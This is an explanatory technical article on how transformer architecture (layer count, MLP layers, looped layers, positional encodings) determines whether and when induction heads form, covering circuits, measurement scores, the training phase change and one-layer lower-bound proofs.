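# How model architecture determines whether and when induction heads form

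## What an induction head does and what it needs from a model

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A earlier and A now occurs again, an induction head attends back to that B and raises its probability as the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* while reverse-engineering transformers of one and two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked their formation in 34 models and argued that they might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it has more text to go on. Some models can't form induction heads, and others form them at different points in training,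 in large part because their architectures differ.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). At each position, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training changes the model's weights to give higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A lower loss means a better prediction.

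The model keeps one vector of $d$ numbers per position, where $d$ ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that vocabulary entry, and each layer adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts each vector into one score, called a logit, per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

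A transformer layer usually contains an attention block followed by an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network. The MLP layer processes each position separately, so only attention carries information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. In the standard form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, position $i$ attends to position $j$ with weight

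$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad j \le i,$$

and the head adds $W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$ to $x_i$. Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The weights at each position sum to one. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask: a position can attend to itself and to earlier positions only, since otherwise the model could read off the next token during training.

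Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this computation splits into two independent parts, which they call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, alone determines where the head attends, since $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, alone determines what the head carries over from the positions it attends to. Induction heads depend on this separation, because it lets a head attend to a position based on one piece of information in that position's vector and copy a different piece.

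Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on token order. Most models include information about order through a positional encoding, such as a vector $p_i$ for position $i$ that they add to the embedding.

### The definition, and three operations inside it

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on an artificial text, a sequence of random tokens that repeats. The head must show prefix matching, which means that it attends to positions whose preceding token equals the current token. It must also show copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. (Their published wording has the attended tokens "followed by" the current one. The gloss beside it, the token which induction would suggest comes next, makes clear which position they mean.)

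The tokens have to be random because, on ordinary text, a head can appear to do induction by relying on statistics from training. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads were substantially copying heads. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one and makes them more probable. On random tokens, no continuation is more plausible than another, so a head scores well only if it uses the pair that occurred earlier in the sequence. Real heads show both properties imperfectly, and their scores form a continuum, though with a clear group far above chance.

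The definition leaves the mechanism open, but any mechanism must perform three steps, called here the shift, the match and the copy. In the shift, each position gets a record of the token just before it. In the match, the head compares the current token with those records and attends where they agree. In the copy, it predicts the token at the attended position. In symbols, with $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, the head at position $i$ should attend to every $j$ for which $t_{j-1} = t_i$ and raise the logit of $t_j$. If A has occurred several times with different successors, the attention spreads over all of them, and the prediction leans towards the one that followed A most often.

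### The standard circuit on a short sequence

The usual circuit has two heads. A previous-token head in an early layer attends to the position just before the current one and copies its content forward. An induction head in a later layer uses that content to find where the current token appeared before, then copies the token that followed it as the prediction.

In the sequence X A B C A, the model should predict B next. The embedding of A is $e(A)$, and $r(A)$ is the vector that the previous-token head writes when it attends to an A. That head's matrix $W_O W_V$ maps $e(A)$ to $r(A)$, which points in a different direction, so a later head can distinguish "this token is A" from "the token before this one was A".

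| Position | Token | After the embedding | Layer 1 adds | Match with the query $e(A)$ from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | $e(X) + p_1$ | $r(X)$ | no |
| 2 | A | $e(A) + p_2$ | $r(X)$ | no |
| 3 | B | $e(B) + p_3$ | $r(A)$ | yes |
| 4 | C | $e(C) + p_4$ | $r(B)$ | no |
| 5 | A | $e(A) + p_5$ | $r(C)$ | no |

Position 1 has no predecessor, and the mask lets it attend only to itself, so it falsely records its own token as its predecessor, $r(X)$. The models of Elhage and colleagues start every text with a special token, which takes position 1 and gives an induction head somewhere to attend when it finds no match.

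In layer 2, the head computes its query at position 5 from $e(A)$ and its keys from the $r$ part of each vector. Only the key at position 3 matches the query, so the head attends there. It computes the value at position 3 from $e(B)$, and the output matrix maps this value to the direction that the unembedding converts into the logit of B, which makes B more probable. The key at position 3 uses only the record of A and the value uses only $e(B)$, although the same vector contains both.

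The longer the text, the higher the matching position must score relative to the others to receive most of the attention. With five positions, if the matching one scores 5 after scaling and all others score 0, it receives $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 97% of the attention. With 500 positions, the same score gives it only 23%, and it needs a score near 10 to receive 98%.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, wrote down weight matrices that do exactly this. They fixed the query matrices to the identity, so that the attention score is $x_i^\top W_K x_j$, and used random vectors for embeddings and positions. In high dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a matrix can then store pairs of them as a sum of products. With $u(b)$ for the output vector of token $b$, and superscripts for the layer, the circuit is

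$$W_K^{1} = \sum_i p_i\, p_{i-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^{2} = \sum_a e(a)\, r(a)^\top, \qquad W_O^{2} = \sum_b u(b)\,\big(W_V^{2} e(b)\big)^\top .$$

The matrix $W_K^1$ performs the shift by pairing each position with the one before it. $W_K^2$ performs the match by pairing each token with the record of itself, and $W_O^2$ does the copying. Bietti and colleagues found that training brought their simplified model close to this solution. They also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on sequences in which certain trigger tokens had a different successor in each sequence. After the successors' first appearance, the model predicted them with over 99% accuracy when the triggers stayed the same across sequences, and 95% when the triggers also varied.

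Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also found these three parts, by studying how a model's weights change during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they trained a two-layer attention-only model (one without MLP layers) to recall the label paired with an item earlier in the context. They proved that under idealised conditions (all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction), the weights can vary along only 19 dimensions, however large the model. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the query item to the retrieved items, and one outputs the label. When they trained only those three, the head formed slightly sooner. This is very direct evidence for the three-part decomposition, although the model is far simpler than any in use.

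### K-composition

The link between the two heads has a name. Elhage and colleagues speak of K-composition when the output of an earlier head enters the key vectors of a later head and so changes where the later head attends. Q-composition is the same thing with queries, and V-composition with values, where it changes what the later head moves. To measure K-composition they multiply the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors,

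$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

less the value expected for random matrices. The subscript $F$ denotes the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the two-layer model they took apart, one first-layer head composed in this way with several second-layer heads, and no other composition stood out. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were the induction heads.

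Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account by replacing heads' attention scores in small attention-only models, and described the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Replacing the previous-token head's scores with exact attention to the previous token undid 99% of the increase in loss caused by deleting the head. Replacing the induction head's scores with exact A-to-B matching undid only about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10%. So the theory describes the previous-token head almost exactly, but the induction head does more than the matching in the theory.

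Experiments that remove heads from larger models show that induction depends on previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that deleting eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, cut its accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05% to zero, while deleting random heads did no harm. In OLMo 1B, another open model, accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero. Those baselines are very low, so the results are better evidence that the dependence exists than of its size.

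K-composition is the common solution, though apparently not the only one. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a circuit that works on positions. The earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positional embeddings. The induction head then shifts those embeddings forward by one position and attends to the resulting positions. This shift happens on the query side and requires a positional encoding in the residual stream.

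### How researchers measure induction

The main measure is the prefix-matching score. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compute it on $n$ random tokens, usually 50, that appear twice in a row:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\; i-(n-1)} .$$

The token at position $i$ also appeared at position $i-n$, so $i-(n-1)$ is the position right after that earlier occurrence. A perfect head scores 1. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens repeated in four copies and average over the earlier repeats. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports best-head scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for eight small open models. A random head would score about 0.011.

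The copying score measures the other half of the definition. Olsson and colleagues take a head's direct contribution to the logits, subtract the mean, and keep only the increases. They then compute the attended token's share of the total across all tokens in the sample and rescale that share to run from −1 to 1. The same head can score very differently on prefix matching and copying. In a 40-layer model, one head that helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, perhaps because later layers process its output further. A third score, for previous-token heads, is the average attention from each position to the one before it on ordinary text.

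All three need an attention pattern or at least a head, and a recurrent network has neither, so researchers can only examine its output. Aoyama and colleagues count how often a model's top prediction is right in the second half of a repeated random sequence. This is a form of associative recall, the task of returning the value that went with a given key earlier in the context.

The in-context learning score measures the whole model. It is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A score of −0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, as a geometric average. This is a broader notion of in-context learning than learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Aoyama and colleagues note that Yin and Steinhardt attribute that narrower ability to a different set of heads.

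Ablation means deleting a component and measuring what changes. In a full ablation, the researcher sets a head's output to zero and lets everything downstream change. In a pattern-preserving ablation, later heads keep their attention patterns from before the deletion. A previous-token head works by steering the attention of a later head, so a pattern-preserving ablation leaves that effect in place and makes the head look unimportant. Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation on induction heads and found that these heads supply almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. They consider such evidence only suggestive for models with MLP layers. *Reading Without a Reader* supports their caution with the finding that, in Pythia 70M, deleting the MLP layer beside the top induction head damaged in-context copying more than deleting the head did.

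### The phase change

Induction heads tend to form abruptly. In every model with more than one layer, Olsson and colleagues saw the prefix-matching scores of some heads jump within a short window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which they called the phase change. Over the same window, the in-context learning score went from weaker than −0.15 nats to about −0.4, where it stayed, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. In a small model trained on a synthetic matching task, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second appear together, just as the loss drops. The timing of the change depends on batch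 size and context length. Aoyama and colleagues fitted it as $e^{13.26} B^{-0.37} C^{-0.62}$ training updates, for batches of $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, and found that the number of parameters made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion. The jump also does not seem to need special data at the right moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the training samples that most influence induction heads are spread evenly over training, which suggests a steady accumulation that becomes visible all at once. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but this does not prove that one causes the other. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn at this point to compose layers in general, with induction heads as one of several results.

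### Where the shift comes from

Matching and copying require little from an architecture. One head can compare two vectors through its QK circuit and copy a token through its OV circuit, and one-layer models contain many copying heads. The shift, which gives the key at position $j$ information about the token at $j-1$, is harder to achieve. A key that the head computes from the token at $j$ alone lacks this information, so an ordinary transformer needs an earlier layer to supply it. Other designs can use a positional encoding, a key that mixes in the neighbouring key, a short convolution over the last few tokens, or a recurrent state that still holds the previous token when the next one arrives. For any architecture, we should therefore ask which component performs the shift and how readily the model can learn to use it during training.

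## Why one ordinary attention layer is not enough

With a single attention layer, the score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends only on the tokens $t_i$ and $t_j$ and their positions, so it can't reflect the predecessor $t_{j-1}$. Adding a second head to the layer doesn't help because, as Elhage and colleagues stress, heads in the same layer run in parallel. One head can write each token's predecessor into the residual stream, but by then the other head has already computed its keys.

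The right continuation is B for the sequence A B C D A and D for C B A D A. B is at position 2 and D at position 4 in both sequences. A one-layer head at the final A therefore gives B the same score in both sequences, and likewise D, so it can't prefer B in the first and D in the second.

This does not yet prove that the model fails. One head could deliver the information that A stood at position 1, another that B stood at position 2, and the MLP layer after the attention could combine the two. This is quite feasible with five tokens, but with thousands, the attention layer would have to deliver nearly the whole text to the last position. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, made this argument precise by counting bits.

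### The proof

Their strict version of the task requires the model to output, at every position of every sequence, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there was none. They show that no small one-layer transformer can do this, because such a transformer would let two people solve a communication problem by exchanging fewer bits than the problem needs.

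In the INDEX problem, Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, $f = (f_1, \dots, f_k)$, and Bob holds an index $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his index, and Bob must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Her message must be at least $k$ bits long. If it had a fixed length shorter than that, there would be fewer than $2^k$ possible messages for $2^k$ possible strings, so two different strings would produce the same message. Those strings differ in at least one bit, and Bob would get that bit wrong for one of them.

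Alice and Bob now write their inputs as one sequence of $n = 2k+1$ tokens over the three symbols 0, 1 and ?,

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, \texttt{?}\,,$$

where Bob sets $e_i$ to ? if $i = i^*$ and to 0 otherwise. The final token is ?, its only earlier occurrence is $e_{i^*}$, and the token after that is $f_{i^*}$. A model that solves the induction task therefore outputs the answer to INDEX at the last position.

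With $k = 3$, $f = (1, 0, 1)$ and index 2, the sequence looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Who knows it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

The correct output at position 7 is 0, the token at position 4. Suppose that both people have a copy of the model. For one head, write $w_j = \exp(q_7 \cdot k_j)$ for the unnormalised weight of position $j$. Both know the query $q_7$, since it comes from the final ?. Alice can work out the keys and values at positions 2, 4 and 6, because each depends only on a token she holds and its position. She computes

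$$Z_A = w_2 + w_4 + w_6, \qquad a = \frac{w_2 v_2 + w_4 v_4 + w_6 v_6}{Z_A},$$

and sends Bob $a$, which is a vector of $m$ numbers, and $\log Z_A$, which is one number. Bob computes the same kind of sums for his own positions and the last one, $Z_B = w_1 + w_3 + w_5 + w_7$ and $b = w_1 v_1 + w_3 v_3 + w_5 v_5 + w_7 v_7$. The head's exact output at position 7 is then

$$\frac{Z_A\, a + b}{Z_A + Z_B}.$$

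They do this for every head at once. Bob then adds up the outputs, applies the rest of the model, and reads off the answer.

It remains to count the message. If the model works with $p$ bits of precision, Sanford and colleagues show that Alice can round her numbers to a precision of $3p$ bits and still leave Bob with an error below $2^{-p}$, too small to change the output. (She sends the logarithm because $Z_A$ itself, a sum of exponentials, can be enormous.) For $h$ heads the message takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits, where $C$ is a fixed constant. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work,

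$$hmp \;\ge\; \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

So heads times embedding dimension times bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

The argument depends on Alice being able to do her share alone. Her $a$ and $Z_A$ are the same whether Bob's index is 1, 2 or 3, so together they must contain all of her bits. The bound holds for any positional encoding and for an MLP of any size after the attention layer, since Bob can run the MLP. It does not apply if the key at $f_i$ also depends on $e_i$, because Alice could then no longer compute that key. The modified one-layer models in later sections avoid the bound this way.

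A two-layer transformer also avoids this lower bound on size. For a vocabulary of at most $n$ tokens, the construction of Bietti and colleagues uses a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision proportional to $\log n$. Identifying a position takes roughly $\log_2 n$ bits, so 20 bits can distinguish a million positions. Doubling the context therefore adds a fixed number of bits to the two-layer model, while it doubles the minimum size of the one-layer model.

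Researchers have used the same kind of argument on other tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) reduces INDEX to a task in which the input lists $M$ edges of a graph and the model must name the node that a given edge leads to. For one layer, the product of heads, width and precision must again grow in proportion to $M$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists recognizing properly nested brackets as another task that, by communication arguments, a small single layer cannot do.

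The game doesn't work for two layers, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's positions already contain information from Bob's tokens. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that no protocol with a short message can reproduce everything that a small two-layer model computes. A two-layer transformer with width and precision of order $\log N$ can check whether the two halves of an input of length $N$ are identical, but two people holding one half each need about $N/2$ bits to do that. Lower bounds for deeper models need more complex tools, such as the game with many players and several rounds in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024).

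### What the bound leaves open

The bound describes how model size must grow with context length, so a one-layer model can still solve the task if it is large enough for its context. In one model that solves the example above, a single head attends equally to all seven positions, and the value at position $2i$ has $2^{i-1} f_i$ as its first coordinate. These sum to $1 + 0 + 4 = 5$, which is 101 in binary. A ? at position $2i-1$ contributes $i$ to a second coordinate, which comes to 2. The function after the attention layer then reads the second binary digit of 5 and outputs 0. This works for any $k$, provided that the numbers have somewhat more than $k$ bits.

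The theorem excludes a one-layer model of fixed size that keeps working as the context grows, but it doesn't exclude one of ordinary width at a context of 1,023 tokens. That length requires only 511 bits from Alice, or about 8,000 if each $f_i$ can be any of 50,000 tokens. A layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, as in the smallest GPT-2, delivers about 12,300 bits to every position at 16-bit precision. There is little reason, though, to expect training to find a code that packs the required bits into a wide layer's output.

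The theorem also covers only models that are right every time, but a model may fail on rare sequences and still predict well on average. Sanford and colleagues report that *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) has an average-case bound for one layer on function composition, a related but harder task in which the model looks up one value and uses it to look up another. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, allow a small error in the output probabilities and include layer normalisation (a rescaling of each vector) and feed-forward layers. For a task that matches the last three symbols of a sequence of length $T$, they find that a one-layer model with $H$ heads and width $d$ must satisfy $2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3$. However, they allow an error of only $1/(3T)$, or about 0.0003 for a thousand symbols, and a language model can exceed that and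 still predict well.

Bietti and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on their sequences with changing successors. It predicted the successors correctly about 55% of the time, which is far above guessing among 65 characters but far below their two-layer model. They suggest that the gap may arise because one attention layer has difficulty modelling three-way interactions. Induction requires such an interaction between the current token, the candidate and the candidate's predecessor.

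The heuristics behind partial success are fairly well understood. Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer attention-only models as a combination of bigrams, which predict from the current token alone, and skip-trigrams, which have the form "A … B, then C". If A occurred anywhere earlier and the current token is B, the model raises the probability of C. Copying heads produce the skip-trigrams in which C is the same token as A, and they can pass for induction heads on ordinary text. For example, an earlier "Potter" makes "Potter" more likely after "Harry", because the weights already link the two names. One-layer models trained on ordinary text rely heavily on such patterns. They can do somewhat more than a list of skip-trigrams would allow, because attention weights must sum to one, which lets an earlier token draw attention away from another.

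One layer may ignore the context altogether if the data allow it. *Attention with Markov* (2025) studies single-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the last few symbols fix the probabilities of the next one. The models could not form an induction head, so they learned the transition probabilities in their weights. Often they did worse, getting stuck predicting each symbol by its overall frequency.

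### Matching more than one token with two layers

Two layers can do more than the basic task. In a Markov chain of order $s$, the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the last $s$ symbols. If the researcher draws a new chain for every sequence, the model can't store the probabilities and has to estimate them from the context. It can estimate them well by finding every earlier place where the last $s$ symbols occurred in the same order and counting what came next. An induction head does this for $s = 1$ when it spreads its attention over several matches. For larger $s$, the head must match a longer history, and Rajaraman and colleagues call such a head an induction head of order $s$.

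The obvious way to build one is to give the first layer $s$ heads. One attends to the previous position, the next to the position before that, and so on. This needs more heads for each additional symbol. Earlier work by Edelman, Nichani and their respective colleagues had suggested that shallow models really do need them. Rajaraman and colleagues then found that two layers with a single head each could learn chains up to order 4, and three layers chains of order 8, the highest they tried. The constructions that followed look like this:

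| Layers | Heads in first layer | Uses MLP and normalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $s$ | no | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| $\lceil \log_2(s+1) \rceil + 1$ | 1 | no | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| 3 | 1 | yes | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| 2 | 2 | yes | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |
| 2 | 1 | yes | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |

In the second row each layer doubles the stretch of text that a position has a record of. After one layer a position holds itself and its predecessor, after two layers four symbols, after three layers eight. (The published theorem leaves out the "+1". Without it, a single layer would suffice for order 1, which contradicts the one-layer bound. The proof gathers the history first and needs one more layer to match it.)

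The last two rows come from *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), which settled how few layers suffice. Its construction packs the history into one vector. At each position $n$, the first-layer head attends to the $s$ preceding positions with weights that triple at each step back. Up to scaling, it writes

$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{s} 3^i\, e(t_{n-i}).$$

The final position $T$ needs a matching summary of the last $s$ symbols, including the current one:

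$$U_T = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} 3^i\, e(t_{T-i}).$$

Suppose $s = 2$ and the text contains A B C and now ends in A B. At the final B, $U_T = e(B) + 3e(A)$. At the C, $V = 3e(B) + 9e(A) = 3U_T$, so the two vectors differ only in length. Normalisation removes that difference, and their cosine similarity is 1. At a position that follows B A, $V = 3e(A) + 9e(B)$, and the similarity is 0.6 if the embeddings are perpendicular, as the construction assumes. A second-layer head that multiplies these similarities by a large number attends almost entirely to the true matches.

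The three-layer construction spent one layer on $U$ and another on $V$. With two heads, the first layer can compute both side by side. To manage with one head, *What One Cannot, Two Can* lets the MLP layer compute $U$ from $V$:

$$U_n = V_n + e(t_n) - 3^s e(t_{n-s}).$$

The MLP has to add the current symbol, which is already in the residual stream, and remove the oldest one. The oldest symbol holds more than two thirds of the total weight in $V_n$, so the MLP can pick it out with a simple threshold.

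This makes the MLP layer essential to the circuit, which it was not in accounts of induction in attention-only models. A result from Rajaraman and colleagues supports this. If attention in the first layer depends only on position, as it does for a previous-token head, an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer can't form an induction head of order 4 or higher. Their trained two-layer models, which had MLP layers and normalisation, did learn order 4.

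The weights in the sum run up to $3^s$, so the number of bits each parameter needs grows with both $s$ and $\log T$. The existence of this circuit doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The accompanying proof about gradient descent covers only order 1, in a reduced model in which the positional scores and one attention scale are trained and the MLP is assumed to be correct. For higher orders, the evidence is experimental. In a two-layer model trained on chains of order 3, the first-layer attention rose over the three preceding positions and dropped to zero beyond them, as in the construction.

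### Following several links

Following a chain of matches appears to require more layers, although matching a longer history does not. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define the $k$-hop induction task, where $k$ now counts hops. The model performs induction $k$ times, each time starting from the position where the previous hop landed. In the sequence B C A B A, the last A matches the A at position 3, which is followed by B, so the one-hop answer is B. That B, at position 4, matches the B at position 1, which is followed by C, so the two-hop answer is C.

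A transformer can follow $k$ hops with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, using one head per layer and a constant width, so it doesn't need a separate layer for each hop. The first two layers form an ordinary induction circuit at every position simultaneously, which gives each position a pointer to the place one hop away. In the third layer, each position follows its pointer and copies the pointer stored there, which gives it a two-hop pointer. The fourth layer turns two-hop pointers into four-hop pointers, and each further layer doubles the number of hops again. One hop therefore takes two layers, two hops take three, and sixteen take six.

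Sanford and colleagues can rule out a transformer that does $k$ hops in fewer layers only by assuming a widely held conjecture. The conjecture is that a network of many machines, each with a small memory, needs about $\log N$ rounds of communication to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$. They show that such a network can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth. If the conjecture holds, the depth needed for $k$ hops must therefore grow in proportion to $\log k$, as long as heads times width stays below $k^{1-\epsilon}$ for some positive $\epsilon$, and $k$ grows as a power of the sequence length no greater than one half. If the conjecture is false, the upper bound on depth still holds, but the lower bound is no longer supported. The one-layer theorem does not rely on any such conjecture.

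Their training runs show the same relationship between depth and hops. They trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters from an alphabet of four, with up to 16 hops. Models with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers of the construction. A one-layer model can also compensate for its lack of depth by producing intermediate tokens before its answer. It then needs at least $k$ such tokens for $k$ hops, unless its size grows at least as fast as $n/k^6$.

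### One layer, applied twice

As some people have pointed out online, a single layer can form induction heads if its second head reads what the first has written, or if the whole layer runs twice. Neither case is a counterexample to the theorem. Two heads that run one after the other, each with its own weights, are a two-layer transformer without the MLP layer in between. If the same layer runs twice, the key at $f_i$ in the second pass contains what that position received from $e_i$ in the first. Alice can't compute that key alone, so the proof no longer applies.

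The version with shared weights adds another round of attention without adding another set of parameters, whereas an ordinary second layer adds both. If the layer has a shift head and a match head, the shift head could write its records in the first pass, while the match head has nothing to match. In the second pass, the match head could match against those records in its keys, while the shift head repeats what it did in the first.

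Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that one layer can solve the $k$-hop task if it runs $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ times, the same number as for separate layers. For ordinary induction that means two passes. They also trained such models on sequences of 256 letters from an alphabet of four, where guessing gives at least 25%:

| Model | Accuracy, 16 hops | Accuracy, 32 hops |
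|---|---|---|
| One layer, one pass | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| One layer, six passes | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Six separate layers | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The looped layer has a sixth of the parameters of the six-layer model and performs nearly as well. By the formula, 32 hops should take seven passes, so trained models apparently need slightly fewer on random sequences. These results are good evidence that induction needs composition but not separate weights for the shift and the match, at least on synthetic tasks.

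A shared layer can perform a different operation each time it is applied, so it could supply the two that induction requires. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a looped two-layer block to follow eight links in a graph and read its predictions after each loop. The block performed different computations in different loops using the same weights.

The evidence is thinner for real language models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 36 layer applications, in which a block of eight layers runs twice, with ten ordinary layers before it and ten after. Heads in the shared block showed similar patterns of induction behaviour in both passes. But the model has 28 distinct layers, enough to keep the shift and the match in different weights, so it doesn't test whether one set of weights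 could do both. In a smaller task, where the model must infer the labels of images from examples in the context, a block of four layers run three times learned to use the context earlier than twelve separate layers did. A plain four-layer model also learned earlier than the twelve-layer one, so the advantage may come more from having few distinct layers than from looping.

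## How depth and MLP layers change when and where induction heads form

A second attention layer makes induction possible in a small transformer, but most language models have many more than two layers, and nearly all have MLP layers. The main evidence on how additional depth and MLP layers affect induction heads comes from the 34 models that Olsson and colleagues studied, which include series of increasing depth, with and without MLP layers.

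### The models in the sweep

Twelve of the models are small, one attention-only and one with MLP layers at each depth from one to six layers. All twelve have a residual stream of width 768, 12 heads per layer and a context of 8,192 tokens. Olsson and colleagues trained each for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved 200 snapshots, about one every 50 million tokens. They also trained the same twelve designs on a dataset of internet books. Six full-scale models, all with MLP layers, range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The remaining four are one- and two-layer models with smeared keys, which give each key access to the previous token, and ordinary models of the same sizes for comparison.

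The one-layer models had no phase change, with or without MLP layers. All the deeper models went through the phase change described earlier, which left them with about 0.4 nats of in-context learning. So an MLP layer can't replace the second attention layer in practice, at least at this size and with this training. The lower bound in the previous section does not guarantee this, because it allows a wide enough one-layer model to succeed.

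Olsson and colleagues give a range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but in their training details they give roughly 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The second range is the better guide to those models because it refers to them specifically.

The small models are also the better test of depth. They all have the same width, whereas in the full-scale series width grows with depth, at 128 times the number of layers. The full-scale models also have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, mostly at twice the step count of the one before. For the four smaller models in that series, the snapshot at 2.15 billion tokens is followed by one at about 4.3 billion. A change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens lasts only slightly longer than that interval. The snapshots are enough to show that induction heads form early at every size, but not whether a 16-layer model forms them somewhat sooner than a 4-layer one.

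Even among the small models, the agreement in timing across depths could come partly from shared training conditions. All of them followed the same schedule, and those trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change. Olsson and colleagues argue that no scheduled change set off the phase change, and the other scheduled change, a cut in weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, came too late to matter. Each model was also trained only once, so we don't know how much the timing would vary between runs of the same design.

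### What more than two layers adds

After the phase change, the in-context learning score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found this strange and checked whether it came from their choice to compare the 50th and 500th tokens. When they used the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, and varied the earlier one, the models' scores still differed only slightly.

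Large models predict better than small ones at every position, and they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After the 50th token, loss falls by the same 0.4 nats in large and small models, but large models start from a much lower loss, where a further reduction of that size is probably harder to achieve. The equal drop therefore doesn't show that large models use context no better than small ones.

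Depth matters when the task requires a step beyond basic induction. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies sequences in which the next token depends on a token some fixed distance back, and the model must work out from the context which of several distances applies. Two-layer transformers could not solve this with any number of heads tried. Three-layer transformers could, and adding more layers did not help. In the three-layer models, the first layer extracted the transition probabilities for the candidate distances, the second combined this evidence over the sequence, and the third attended to the token at the chosen distance. Basic induction does not require choosing between distances, which may be why the phase change looks so similar in models with two or more layers.

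### Where the heads sit

An induction head could form in any layer from the second onwards, since it only requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In Olsson and colleagues' attention-only models, however, induction heads formed in the last layer. In their five- and six-layer models with MLPs, the heads formed more often in the second-to-last layer. In the full-scale models they formed in still earlier layers, and in those with 24 or 40 layers, most were in the first half.

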